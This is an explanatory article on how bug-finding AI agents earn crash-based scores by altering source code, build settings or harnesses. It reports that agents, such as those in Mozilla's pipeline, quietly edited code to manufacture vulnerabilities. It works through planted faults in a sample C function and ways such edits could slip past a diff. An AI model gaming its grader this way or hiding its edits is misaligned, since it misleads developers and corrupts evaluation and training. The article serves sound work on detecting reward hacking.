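# Manufactured crashes: when bug-finding agents alter source code, build flags or test harnesses

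## How a bug-finding agent is scored by crashes

A bug-finding agent is a language model that searches a program for flaws by reading source code, running commands and trying inputs. Researchers and AI companies often score such an agent by whether it makes the program crash, because software can easily detect a crash. A manufactured crash is one that depends on the agent having changed the program, its build settings or the code that runs it, when the task does not allow that change.

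Most of the scoring method comes from fuzzing, an older technique in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Google has run a public fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) reports that OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects. The service keeps an input that triggers each vulnerability, and several benchmarks for bug-finding agents draw their tasks from these records.

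### The parts of a crash test

The target is the program or library in which the agent looks for a bug. Many targets are libraries, such as image decoders, which do nothing until some other program calls them. A test harness fills that gap: it is a small program that reads an input, usually a file, and passes the bytes to a function in the target. (The software that gives the model its tools and instructions is the scaffold, though many papers call that a harness too.)

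A C or C++ program that reads or writes outside its own memory often keeps running without a visible error. A sanitizer is a compiler feature, enabled by a flag, that exposes such errors by adding checks around risky operations such as memory accesses. When a check fails at run time, the program stops and prints a report. AddressSanitizer catches accesses outside a block of memory or to memory the program has already released, MemorySanitizer catches the use of values that the program never set, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose behavior the language does not define.

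A proof of concept is the evidence that a bug exists. In most of these tasks, it is a single input file. The crash oracle is the automatic check that decides whether a submitted result counts as a crash. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its oracle in detail. The agent submits a file to a server, which copies it into a fresh container (an isolated, disposable software environment) without network access and runs the test harness on it. The run counts as a crash if it produces a report from one of the three sanitizers, or if it ends in an abort or a segmentation fault (the operating system stops a program for accessing forbidden memory). A run that only times out or leaks memory does not count. The server returns two values: whether the file triggered a crash, and how many different crashes the agent has caused so far.

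A crash oracle misses flaws in a program's logic, such as a missing permission check, because they don't trigger a sanitizer. A crash also doesn't by itself give an attacker control. *CyberBinGym* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents compare patched and unpatched programs without their source code. The best agent recovered the target bug in 88% of tasks and turned it into a working exploit in 20%.

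### A function with nothing to find

The running example is the following C function. It reads a record whose first byte, n, gives the length of the rest, and copies n bytes into a 16-byte buffer.

```
1  int parse_record(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
2      uint8_t buf[16];
3      if (size < 1) return -1;       /* no length byte */
4      size_t n = data[0];
5      if (n > 16) return -1;         /* would not fit in buf */
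6      if (n > size - 1) return -1;   /* input too short */
7      memcpy(buf, data + 1, n);
8      return checksum(buf, n);       /* adds up the first n bytes */
9  }
```

Its test harness only has to load a file into memory and call parse_record on the bytes. The copy on line 7 can't write past the end of buf, because line 5 ensures that n is at most 16 when the copy starts. It can't read past the end of the input either, because line 6 ensures that at least n bytes remain after the length byte. A length byte of 16 followed by 16 bytes fills the buffer exactly. A length byte of 17 fails the check on line 5, whatever follows it, and a length byte of 16 followed by only three bytes fails the check on line 6. No input to this function will produce a memory error, however long an agent searches.

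Suppose line 5 were blank. A file with a length byte of 32 and 32 further bytes would then reach the copy, which would run 16 bytes past the end of buf. With AddressSanitizer switched on, the program would stop there and print a report along these lines, here much shortened:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 32
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 parse_record   record.c:7
    #2 main           harness.c:12
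'buf' (line 2) <== memory access overflows this variable
```

The top line gives the type of error, which here is a buffer overrun on the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables. The numbered lines are the stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the error, with the innermost call first. Each call in the chain is a stack frame. If line 6 were the blank one instead, a file with a length byte of 16 and three more bytes would make the program read past the end of the input. If the harness kept the input in a heap block (memory the program requests while running) of exactly the input's size, the report would show a heap-buffer-overflow and a read. That is the most common type in CyberGym, with 458 of its 1,507 tasks.

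Oracles use these few facts. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, discard stack frames that belong to the sanitizer or the C library, then combine the sanitizer, the error type and the top three remaining frames into a crash signature. Two files with the same signature count as one crash. In the report above, discarding the memcpy frame leaves parse_record at the top.

### One attempt, from description to score

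CyberGym takes its tasks from 188 real projects. In the main setting, the agent receives the source code from just before developers fixed a known bug, along with a short description of the bug (median length 24 words). Its instructions are to produce one raw input file. The agent submits the file with a script that runs the program on it and returns the exit code and printed output. The agent may then revise the file and try again.

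Wang and colleagues trace one successful attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands scaffold. The description named a function, ReadMNGImage, which reads an animated image format, and said that the file's mng_LOOP chunk had to be shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the source for those names, found the function, worked out the chunk's layout and found a sample image among the project's test files. It installed the viewer xxd, which was missing, to inspect the sample byte by byte. Its first malformed image caused no crash. After it added a null byte and submitted again, AddressSanitizer stopped the program and reported a heap-buffer-overflow.

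CyberGym's grader also runs the file on the post-patch program, which contains the developers' fix, and counts a success only if the pre-patch program crashes and the post-patch program does not. The fix is nearly the only difference between the two versions, so an input that crashes only the older one has very probably hit the bug that the fix removed. If both versions crash, the agent has triggered something else, which may still be a real bug. Wang and colleagues collected 759 such crashes during their evaluation and confirmed nine previously unreported vulnerabilities among them.

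Success rates on this test have risen fast. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies have since claimed more than 90%.

### Matching the crash to the bug

A few wrong verdicts are tolerable in a benchmark but do more harm in training, because the model learns from each of them. For that reason, Xiaomi rejected the pre-patch and post-patch comparison when it trained its own models to reproduce vulnerabilities. Its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), raises two objections. If the developers' fix was incomplete, a correct proof of concept still crashes the patched program and receives no reward. If the two versions differ in other ways, an unrelated change can change the verdict.

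Xiaomi's reward instead compares the agent's crash with the sanitizer report for the known bug. Both must have the same error type and the same crash location, meaning the topmost stack frame that belongs to the project's own code. For the faulty variant of parse_record without line 5, that would be a stack-buffer-overflow in parse_record. The comparison uses simple text matching, so the same report always gets the same verdict. Xiaomi found that it could not expect this consistency from a language model acting as judge. The task description states the required error type and function, and the agent receives the full source and the compiled test harness. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar rule for a benchmark.

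The objection about incomplete fixes is valid but affects few cases. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete fixes in their own data and replaced the post-patch versions concerned. Xiaomi's rule also has a weakness, since two different mistakes in one function can produce the same type of error in the same frame. Wang and colleagues caution that the error type a sanitizer reports may not reflect the root cause. Both checks are still much stricter than accepting any crash.

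### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and making the behaviour that scored well more likely. The oracle supplies the score, in the simplest case 1 for an accepted crash and 0 for anything else. At each training step Xiaomi gives the model 1,568 tasks of many kinds, security among them, and has it attempt every task 16 times. What counts is how an attempt did against the others at the same task. In its most basic form, which Xiaomi refines, the calculation is

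A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_16) / 16

where r_i is the reward for attempt i and A_i is its advantage. If four of the 16 attempts end in an accepted crash, the average is 0.25, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. The update then makes the words and commands of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less so. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and there is nothing to learn, so Xiaomi filters such groups out.

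When a run is rewarded, training reinforces everything the agent did before the verdict, whether or not it was useful. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. In training, it makes the score inaccurate, and each rewarded hack also makes the next one more likely.

David Brumley's *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes training environments that follow the same pattern. Brumley is chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, and reports supplying some partner companies with up to 10,000 environments a month. The agent's scaffold makes a setup call, which returns the problem. The agent then gets tools for reading and writing inside a container that holds the vulnerable program, and finally submits an artifact to a grading oracle. The designer has already reproduced at least one flaw, so the task is solvable.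 In Brumley's toy example, the artifact is a long string of As that crashes the program. Brumley wants success checked by running a test, because models readily report successful hacks that they have not carried out.

If any crash earns a reward, the model can collect it repeatedly for the easiest bug. Telling the agent which function to attack avoids that, but does much of the search for it. Brumley instead proposes asking for all the vulnerabilities in the program and grouping the submitted crashes by their stack traces. Suppose an agent submits four files, of which two trigger the same known bug, one triggers a bug that was not on the grader's list and one does nothing. The grader credits two discoveries and adds the new bug to its list. The reward then combines recall, the share of the listed bugs that the agent found, with precision, the share of its submissions that were valid. Brumley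 would also not tell the agent how many bugs to expect, so that finding none remains a possible answer, as it should for parse_record, where it is the correct one.

### Which copy the grader runs

All these oracles need a program to run, and graders get that program from different sources. CyberGym's grader takes only the input file from the agent. The agent may compile and experiment on its own copy of the target, as Wang and colleagues saw agents do, but the grader runs the input on programs that the benchmark's designers built. Zhang and colleagues take the same approach. Their agent can read the source tree but not write to it, and after the session a separate verifier replays every saved file. The reference copy is the source, build settings and test harness as originally supplied, unmodified by the agent. Running the input on that copy in a fresh environment, called a clean re-run,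 also tests whether a crash is genuine.

Other graders run files that the agent could edit, sometimes because the task requires it. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to find a bug, prove it and repair it, working directly in the project's build environment as an engineer would. The grader runs the proof of concept on the unpatched program, which should crash, and then on the program as the agent patched it, which should not. It then runs the project's own functional tests. Grading a repair requires running the repaired code, so the grader has to use the agent's edits. *CyberGym-E2E* locks the test files and the scripts that build and run them.

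Training on ordinary programming tasks raises the same question. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers moved only the submitted patch into a separate environment for grading, leaving behind any other changes to the agent's workspace. In Brumley's design, the agent can write inside the container that holds the program, and the oracle could run the submitted input either there or on a copy of the program kept elsewhere.

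A grader that accepts only bytes from the agent runs them through the original lines 5 and 6 of parse_record, so no file can make the copy on line 7 go wrong. A grader that compiles record.c from the agent's workspace runs whatever version of those lines is there, and the agent may have changed them.

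## What makes a crash manufactured

Whether a crash is manufactured depends on what the same input would have done without the agent's changes. Let C(S, B, H, x) be 1 if the input x crashes the program when someone compiles source S with settings B and runs it with test harness H, and 0 if it doesn't. B covers run-time settings too, such as environment variables. Let S₀, B₀ and H₀ be the reference copy, and S₁, B₁ and H₁ the versions in the agent's workspace. A crash is a candidate for the label "manufactured" if

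C(S₁, B₁, H₁, x) = 1 and C(S₀, B₀, H₀, x) = 0.

Suppose an agent deletes line 5 of parse_record and submits the earlier record with a length byte of 32. The edited function crashes and the original rejects the record, so the crash is a candidate for being manufactured. It isn't yet confirmed, because some tasks allow some edits.

### Restoring one component at a time

To find out which change the crash depends on, a reviewer can restore one component from the reference copy and run x again. If C(S₀, B₁, H₁, x) = 0, the crash depends on the source edit. The reviewer then tests the build settings and the harness the same way, and can restore single files or lines to narrow the search within the source.

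Undoing one change at a time can mislead when two changes cause a crash only in combination. Suppose the agent makes the check on line 5 conditional, so that the compiler omits it whenever the build defines a macro named TRUSTED_INPUT, and then defines that macro in the build settings. Restoring either the source or the settings stops the crash, because the compiler omits the check only when both changes are present.

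Redundant changes are harder to spot. Suppose the agent deletes line 6, which checks that the input is long enough, and also edits the harness to pass a size 64 bytes larger than the file. The input is a length byte of 16 followed by three bytes.

| Source | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| agent's | agent's | crash |
| reference | agent's | crash, because line 6 compares n with the inflated size |
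| agent's | reference | crash, because line 6 is missing |
| reference | reference | no crash |

A reviewer who restores one component at a time sees the crash survive every time and may conclude that the edits were irrelevant. Three components give eight combinations, and running all of them reveals the smallest set of changes that is enough to cause the crash. Any combination that doesn't compile has no value of C, and recording it as 0 would blame the wrong component.

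Input and settings can also be hard to tell apart. Mozilla has published tools that let agents run test cases in its Firefox browser. One of them, according to PyPI's *Firefox security audit MCP tools*, bundles a test case with browser preferences and environment variables. The preferences belong in B, because if a reviewer treats the whole bundle as x, a clean re-run replays the agent's settings along with its web page, and the crash comes back.

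### Leftover edits, faulty harnesses and races

Sometimes an agent makes an edit that isn't needed to cause the crash. Suppose parse_record already lacks line 5 in the supplied source, and the agent deletes line 6 as well while experimenting. The 32-byte record crashes both versions, so the bug is genuine despite the extra edit. The reviewer should still compare the crash signatures, because an input can crash the edited program in one place and the original in another.

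The defect may also be in the harness that came with the task. Suppose that harness loads each file into a 64-byte array without checking the file's length. A 100-byte file crashes the reference copy before parse_record starts. The crash isn't manufactured, since the agent changed nothing, but it doesn't reveal a bug in parse_record either. An agent that recognises the defect and submits such files as evidence of a bug in the target is still reward hacking.

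Race conditions are bugs that appear only when two threads or processes act in an unlucky order, so C has no fixed value for them. Let p be the probability that x crashes the reference copy in a single run. If p is 0.2, ten independent runs all miss the crash with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A grader that rejects a bug when ten runs produce no crash would therefore wrongly reject about one in nine such bugs. It takes 21 runs to bring that risk below 1%, and 90 runs if p is 0.05. Ten runs without a crash rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of p above about 26%.

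An agent can make a race easier to hit by adding a pause to the target between the two conflicting steps. If the unmodified target also crashes now and then, the pause has only made a real crash more frequent. But if the unmodified target never crashes in many runs, the pause may have created an order of events that normal timing rules out. Widening the race from outside the target, as an attacker sometimes can, gives better evidence that the crash is real. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a bug that a model triggered by sending thousands of certificate hashes, which kept a vulnerable copying loop running for longer.

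### Failed re-runs without tampering

Old evidence often fails a clean re-run for ordinary reasons. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) re-ran a published benchmark in which a language-model system had tried to reproduce 102 known vulnerabilities. Each case came with a script and a stated result. Chen began with a pilot of 20 cases. The benchmark listed ten of them as successes, but only three of those ten produced a crash or other sign of the vulnerability on a clean snapshot.

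Most of the failures had mundane causes. Some cases used operating-system images so old that their package sources had expired, some proofs of concept didn't compile, and some of the supplied files were defective. Chen got three further cases in the pilot to work without changing the exploits, by editing one to three lines of their build files, mostly to point them at an archive of old packages.

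A fair test for tampering requires running the agent's versions and the reference copy side by side in the same fresh environment, which is possible only with a saved copy of the agent's workspace. If neither crashes, the result is no evidence about the agent's edits. Treating the benchmark's claims as C(S₁, B₁, H₁, x) = 1 and the clean runs as C(S₀, B₀, H₀, x) = 0 is unfair because the two results come from different environments. That comparison would have raised suspicion of tampering in seven cases out of ten.

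The check that looks for the crash can also fail. In Chen's run of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, the attack worked, but the script reported failure because it checked for a marker file that nothing had created.

A successful re-run can be just as misleading. Chen took 30 cases that had produced a signal and re-ran them on versions with the official fix, and 20 still produced it. One script, which contains the comment "simulate vulnerability", passes a null argument to a function in the encryption library OpenSSL, and this crashes the fixed version too. Restoring S, B and H can't expose this because the fault is in the submitted proof of concept. The figure of 20 somewhat overstates the problem, since in some cases the expired package sources offered no fix and the "patched" build was still vulnerable. All of these numbers come from one benchmark, and Chen calls them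 exploratory.

### Source edits that Mozilla allows

A crash that depends on an edit can still be good evidence of a bug. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 of the security bugs it fixed in Firefox 150, and for some kinds of bug it let the model change Firefox's source code.

Firefox runs a website's code in a content process, inside a sandbox that limits what the process can do to the rest of the computer. A privileged parent process does what the sandbox forbids, and the two exchange messages. An attacker therefore usually needs one bug to take over the content process and another, called a sandbox escape, to get from there into the parent.

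When a model looks for a sandbox escape, Mozilla allows it to edit the source as long as the edited code runs only in the sandboxed process. The edit stands in for the bug an attacker would first use to take over the content process. After taking it over, the attacker can run any code there, so they can send the parent process any message that an edited Firefox could send. Human researchers work under similar rules. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape, including one that assumes the attacker already controls the content process.

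*Use-after-free in multiple actor destroying using webrender apis (Sandbox esacpe)*, a human-written 2026 report by oskarlindberg348, shows how such an edit works. Its patch adds about 20 lines to the content-process side of Firefox's graphics code. These lines list the same object twice for the parent to destroy. The parent's code, which the patch doesn't change, destroys the object, then reads the freed memory when it reaches the second entry. AddressSanitizer reports this as a heap-use-after-free.

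The web page supplied with the report only draws a green rectangle, which gives no reason to expect a crash without the patch. The crash is therefore a candidate under the formula above. Mozilla still accepted the report, made the parent skip duplicate entries and granted a bounty. One engineer doubted that the bug would be easy to exploit, and oskarlindberg348 replied that a very long list would give an attacker time to reuse the memory. Nobody in the discussion objected to the patch.

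### The threat-model rule

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker can control. An edit is a fair shortcut if it replaces something that an attacker or user could do to the original program. In symbols, there must be some action a, allowed by the threat model, for which

C(S₀, B₀, H₀, x + a) = 1,

where x + a means the original input together with that action. In other words, a change may grant only powers that the threat model already gives the attacker or the user. Unless the task has its own stricter limits on edits, a manufactured crash is a candidate crash that breaks this rule.

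When the goal is a sandbox escape, the agent may edit code in the content process, because the threat model assumes the attacker already controls that process. The edited code must run only there, whichever file it is in. If the parent process also uses an edited function, the edit changes the parent too, which the attacker could not do. The crash must also occur in the parent, because an attacker gains nothing by crashing a process they already control.

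The patch in the colour-picker report needs a different justification. A web page can ask the user to choose a colour, but an automated test can't easily click in the dialog that opens, so the model patched the picker to simulate the choice. It then used the resulting event to make Firefox free a callback (a function stored to run later) while that callback was still in use. Mozilla describes this as a use-after-free in the content process, so assuming that an attacker already controls that process can't justify the patch. The patch is acceptable because users do choose colours, but it wouldn't be if the simulated picker did something that no real picker does, such as returning a choice after the dialog no longer existed.

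An older colour-picker report relied on the attacker's powers instead. In 2023, sonakkbi's *use-after-free in ColorPickerShownCallback* reported that Firefox mishandled several picker callbacks at once. The report included a patch labelled as emulating a compromised content process, and Mozilla also granted a bounty for this report.

The third of Mozilla's cases concerns DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The model intercepted Firefox's calls to the C library's DNS functions and returned the answers of a simulated malicious server. Firefox then read past the end of a buffer and leaked memory from the parent process. Simulating a malicious server is fair, because anyone who runs a DNS server can send any reply they like. But the interception happens after the library has processed the reply, so it could return values that the real library would never pass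 on. The crash is valid only if some real reply would make the library return the same values, which a reviewer can check by running a server that sends that reply.

Deleting line 5 of parse_record fails the rule, since the attacker controls only the bytes of the file, and no sequence of bytes can remove a check from the program. Under a different threat model, even a planted bug can be legitimate. Firefox runs certain libraries inside their own extra sandbox, and Mozilla lets researchers add a memory flaw to such a library to test that sandbox. To earn a bounty, the researcher has to use the flaw to run code in the surrounding process or to make Firefox take a wrong security decision. Crashing the library isn't enough. Mozilla rates a successful result "High Impact", which pays up to $3,000, and pays more if the researcher gets past the sandbox without special access.

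Mozilla's agents have sometimes manufactured crashes. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* quotes Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer, as saying he had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most occurred because the agent changed a precondition, such as by turning on a preference meant for testing or calling a private interface. Vo (2026), in *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos*, reports from an interview with Grinstead that the agent sometimes quietly edited the source code to manufacture a vulnerability. Vo doesn't say how often this happened or show any of the edited code. Mozilla now uses a second agent to check for such edits. Grinstead's figure is small compared with the hundreds of bugs Mozilla fixed, but it can only include the false positives Mozilla noticed.

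Preferences are the least clear-cut case, because users can change them. Mozilla says bugs in non-default configurations are only sometimes eligible for a bounty. Its severity guidelines also allow a lower rating for a bug that requires the user to open the developer tools. "User" in the rule therefore has to mean someone who uses the software normally. Most threat models exclude a person who follows an attacker's instructions to switch on a testing preference.

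### Honest errors, trivial crashes and copied answers

Agents also make honest mistakes about what a crash means. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes false positives that the Ethereum Foundation's security team keeps seeing when it runs agents on the blockchain's software. In one kind, the program stops with an error only in a debug build, the version that developers use for testing. In the version that users run, the number that caused the error wraps around and nothing crashes. In another, the agent constructs an internal value by hand and passes it to a function, although earlier checks would reject any real input that could produce that value.

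If the task left the choice of build open, an agent that picks the debug build has changed nothing in the reference copy and has only misjudged the result. If the supplied settings specified a release build and the agent switched to debug, the crash counts as manufactured, even if the switch was an accident. The label describes how the crash came about, so calling it cheating requires separate evidence of why the agent made the change, such as its recorded reasoning. Human experts make similar mistakes in unfamiliar code, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own researchers may miss something about outside software and report a false positive.

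A trivial crash is real but of no security interest. Mozilla doesn't treat a safe crash of a content process, such as one caused by an attempt to read through a null pointer, as a security issue. Nor does it count a safe crash of the parent process that requires a compromised content process. A model could therefore make only permitted edits and crash code in the parent that it hadn't edited, without finding a security issue.

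An agent copies an answer when it takes a working proof of concept from its training data, the internet or a file left in its workspace. The crash is genuine and occurs in every clean re-run, so restoring the reference copy doesn't reveal the copying, but the score no longer measures the agent's ability to find bugs. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination and treats it separately from grader gaming. Endor Labs, a security company that tests how well coding agents fix vulnerabilities, found in its audit that recall from training was the most common confirmed form of cheating.

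### Whether disclosing the edit changes the verdict

Disclosing a manufactured crash doesn't make it a bug. If an agent deletes line 5 of parse_record and reports the deletion, the original function is still safe and the correct score is still zero. But the agent hasn't deceived anyone, and a developer who reads the report can dismiss it in seconds. If the agent hides the edit, the developer has to work out why the crash won't reproduce, which means first ruling out many innocent explanations, as Chen's results show.

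A disclosed edit can also support a narrower, true claim. Anthropic stated in its published account of a browser exploit that the exploit works only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. The exploit is evidence of what an attacker could do with the bug if those protections failed. The claim that it works against an ordinary browser would have been false.

Permitted edits also need to be disclosed. sonakkbi and oskarlindberg348 both listed their patch as the first step for reproducing the crash. Without it, Mozilla's engineers would have opened a harmless web page and seen no crash, and Mozilla doesn't pay for bugs that its engineers can't identify or fix from the report. The most useful disclosure is the patch itself and the exact version of the source it applies to. Baxevanis also requires evidence that someone other than its writer can run.

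An automatic grader that checks only for a crash gives the same reward whether or not the agent admits that its own edit caused the crash. If that grader runs the agent's copy of the target during training, an agent that manufactures a crash and openly reports doing so still gets the full reward, and training reinforces the edit as well as the honesty.

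## Changes to the source code under test

An agent with write access to the target can edit the program until it crashes. This works only if the grader compiles the agent's copy of the source or runs a program the agent compiled. The edits to parse_record below are constructed examples, and reported cases come at the end of the section.

### An inserted abort call

The C function abort() ends a program immediately. Developers use it, usually through an assertion, to stop a program that has reached a state they thought impossible. An agent could add a call just before the copy in parse_record:

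```
  6      if (n > size - 1) return -1;   /* input too short */
+        abort();
  7      memcpy(buf, data + 1, n);
```

Every record that passes the checks now stops the program. Even a file containing a single zero byte stops it, because the file is a valid record of length 0.

By default, AddressSanitizer prints nothing here, because no memory error has occurred. The operating system ends the process with the signal SIGABRT, which a Linux shell shows as exit code 134. If handle_abort is on, AddressSanitizer prints a report of type ABRT, with a stack trace from abort back to parse_record and the test harness.

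Crash oracles accept aborts because many genuine bugs end in one. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from two browser JavaScript engines and the Linux kernel, and for the engines it counts failed debug checks and other process aborts as types of crash. Zhang and colleagues' oracle also accepts aborts, but it runs inputs only on its own copy of the target. If a grader instead compiled the agent's source and counted distinct crash signatures, an agent could get credit for ten discoveries by adding abort calls to ten different functions.

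Testing whether a program still crashes after a known fix would catch most aborts inserted by an agent. Lee and colleagues used coding agents to rebuild old vulnerable programs from bug reports, so the agents could have planted a crash. Before accepting a task, the researchers apply the developers' fix, rebuild the program and run the same proof of concept several times. An inserted abort would still stop the fixed program, unless the fix replaced the line containing it.

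Xiaomi's matching rule would also reject the abort, because it is a different type of crash from the known memory error. But the task description in *MiMo-V2.6* names the required error type and function, so an agent that could edit the program the grader runs would know which crash to produce.

Comparing the source with the reference copy immediately reveals the added abort. It is unconditional, so the crash it causes can't be evidence of a fault in the original code.

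### A removed bounds check

Deleting line 5 of parse_record produces the stack-buffer-overflow report shown earlier. The report is accurate, since the edited program did write 32 bytes into a 16-byte buffer. The stack trace leads to the copy but does not show that the check is missing. A grader that reads only the report has no reason to reject it, even if it compares the error type and function with those of a known bug.

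The line number may reveal the edit. Deleting line 5 moves the copy up to line 6, so the report lists record.c:6, but line 6 of the supplied file is a length check that writes nothing to memory. An agent can avoid this mismatch by leaving a blank line in place of line 5, and an oracle that compares only function names wouldn't detect it anyway.

A crash that is very easy to trigger can also raise suspicion. Without line 5, any length byte from 17 to 255 causes an overflow if enough data follows. Those are 239 of the 256 possible values, so a random 300-byte file crashes the program about 93% of the time. OSS-Fuzz is unlikely to have missed such a bug in a function it has tested for years, unless the code is new.

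The source comparison shows one missing line. For parse_record, this is enough to establish that the deletion caused the crash, because the original line 5 rejects the submitted record. In a larger program, the reviewer must also determine whether other code makes the deleted check redundant. If it does, the deletion didn't cause the crash.

### A new memory error

An agent can also leave every check in place and add a mistake of its own:

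```
  7      memcpy(buf, data + 1, n);
+        buf[n] = 0;                    /* terminate the string */
  8      return checksum(buf, n);
```

Strings in C end with a zero byte, and programmers sometimes forget to leave room for it. For records of up to 15 bytes, the extra zero falls inside buf. The checksum doesn't read it, so the function returns the same result as before. For a 16-byte record, the zero lands one byte past the end, and AddressSanitizer reports a stack-buffer-overflow with a write of size 1.

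When an agent adds a faulty line to the source code, both the line and the resulting crash report look the same as they would if a developer had made a mistake. A reviewer who sees only the edited file can't tell who wrote the line, but can compare the file with a reference copy to see that the line wasn't in the supplied program.

### A fault that fires on one chosen input

The agent can also make the fault depend on particular bytes, for example by adding this after line 7:

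```
+        if (n == 4 && memcmp(buf, "\x9c\x03\xe1\x5f", 4) == 0)
+            buf[4 * n] = 0;
```

Only a record with a length byte of 4 followed by those four bytes triggers the write past the end of buf. About one random file in 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) starts with the right five bytes. A fuzzer trying 10,000 random inputs a second would take about three and a half years on average to find one. Some fuzzers would be much faster, because they record the values a program compares and copy them into new inputs.

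AddressSanitizer again reports a stack-buffer-overflow with a write of size 1. The source comparison is more revealing here, because the constants in the added code match the bytes in the agent's proof of concept. Developers sometimes make a program stop on one particular input while debugging, but they don't need to write outside a buffer to do so.

The table shows how the original and the four edited versions of parse_record handle four records.

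| Record | Reference copy | Abort call | Line 5 removed | Added zero byte | Chosen-input fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary bytes | accepts | crash | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 16 ordinary bytes | accepts | crash | accepts | crash | accepts |
| length byte 32, then 32 bytes | rejects | rejects | crash | rejects | rejects |
| the 4 chosen bytes | accepts | crash | accepts | accepts | crash |

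A test suite containing only short, valid records would detect the abort call but miss the other three edits. A suite that also included the longest valid record and an overlong one would still miss the chosen-input fault.

A source comparison can fail too. The command git diff normally compares files with the version that git last recorded, so it shows no changes once an agent has committed its edit. The reviewer needs a reference copy stored where the agent can't write. An agent could also delete line 5, compile the program and then put the line back. The source would then match the reference copy, but the compiled program would still lack the check. Rebuilding from the reference copy deals with both problems.

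### Real vulnerabilities that the original never had

A planted bug can be a real vulnerability in the edited program. If someone deployed parse_record without line 5, an attacker could send an overlong record and overwrite memory. The supplied function rejects that record, so it does not have this vulnerability.

*GraftyVul* (2026) uses this difference deliberately to create vulnerable programs. One agent adds a feature containing a vulnerability to a secure project and must keep the project's existing tests passing. Another writes an exploit that must read or change a secret value through the new feature. The system accepts the exploit only if it fails on the secure project and succeeds on the altered one. A candidate for a manufactured crash meets the same condition. This result is a success for *GraftyVul* because it aims to make a vulnerable program, but an agent asked to find a bug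 in the secure project would have found nothing.

Whether a crash is a legitimate finding depends on which version of the code the agent was supposed to examine. In a practice round of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US contest for automated bug-finding systems, the organisers supplied a version of the database engine SQLite into which they had injected bugs. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* reports that the company's agents found some of these bugs and also many other ways to crash the program, at least two of them security-critical. Finding the injected bugs was legitimate because they were in the version the contestants received, but they are not evidence of flaws in the version of SQLite that the public uses.

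Dangerous code also has to be reachable to count as a vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues inserted sinks, operations that become unsafe if the wrong data reaches them, into their benchmark programs. They placed every sink where no input could reach it, so any crash they confirmed had to come from the original code.

### How well language models write bugs

*AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can write realistic bugs on request. The system edits safe C and C++ functions to introduce a weakness that the user chooses from 133 types. The vulnerable functions are meant as training data for software that detects vulnerabilities.

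A model first works out what the function does and where untrusted data enters. The second step is to list the safeguards that prevent the requested weakness, such as bounds checks. For a stack overflow in parse_record, that list would include line 5. The model then edits the code, guided by similar pairs of safe and vulnerable functions. Further steps compare the original and edited versions, run a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) and send failed attempts back for correction. Early prototypes sometimes changed only whitespace, so the system now rejects such edits.

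Lbath and colleagues tested the results on three collections of code. On two of them, a formal verification tool, which searches mathematically for a violation, confirmed the requested weakness in 95% and 91% of attempts. The third contained real-world functions that depended on missing code, so researchers judged a sample of 100 by hand. They reached a verdict on 97 and found the weakness in 90 of those. A single model call doing the whole job succeeded only 31% of the time.

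The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model much weaker than today's best. Lbath and colleagues had trained it further on 3,789 pairs of safe and vulnerable functions, but without that training the system's success rate on one collection fell only from 91% to 85%. To produce a crash, an agent would also need an input that triggers the bug, which *AVIATOR* doesn't provide. The agent could find one by running the edited program, and it would already know what the input had to do. The models in these experiments planted bugs because people asked them to, so the results measure ability and don't show how often an agent would plant bugs while looking for real ones.

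### Logging, assertions and delays

Agents also have good reasons to edit a target. In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) present ASA-Fuzz, a system in which agents add logging to a program so that a fuzzer can track the program's state. The researchers tested it on a chess program written for an earlier hacking contest. The program already had a bug that let a player move a white knight one row too far, because it validated the move before checking the edge of the board. The move overwrote a pointer used for drawing the board, and the next display command sent the program to the wrong address.

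The added code printed the position, the side to move and the number of pieces on each pass through the game loop. The fuzzer kept any input that led to a new position. In two hours it reached more than 100,000 positions, 929 times as many as the standard fuzzer AFL++. Yin and colleagues report the number of positions reached but do not report a crash. If the fuzzer had triggered the crash, it would have exposed an existing bug, because the logging did not change the rules for moving pieces. The same moves followed by the display command would also make the original program corrupt the pointer and then use it.

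Logging added only to observe a program can also introduce a bug, and any crash from that bug is manufactured. The code in ASA-Fuzz copies the 64 squares into a text buffer and adds a zero byte, so the buffer needs at least 65 bytes. If an agent reserved only 64, the logging would write out of bounds. In parse_record, an agent might print data[1] before line 3 to see how a record begins. With a one-byte file, that statement reads past the end of the input, although the original function never does.

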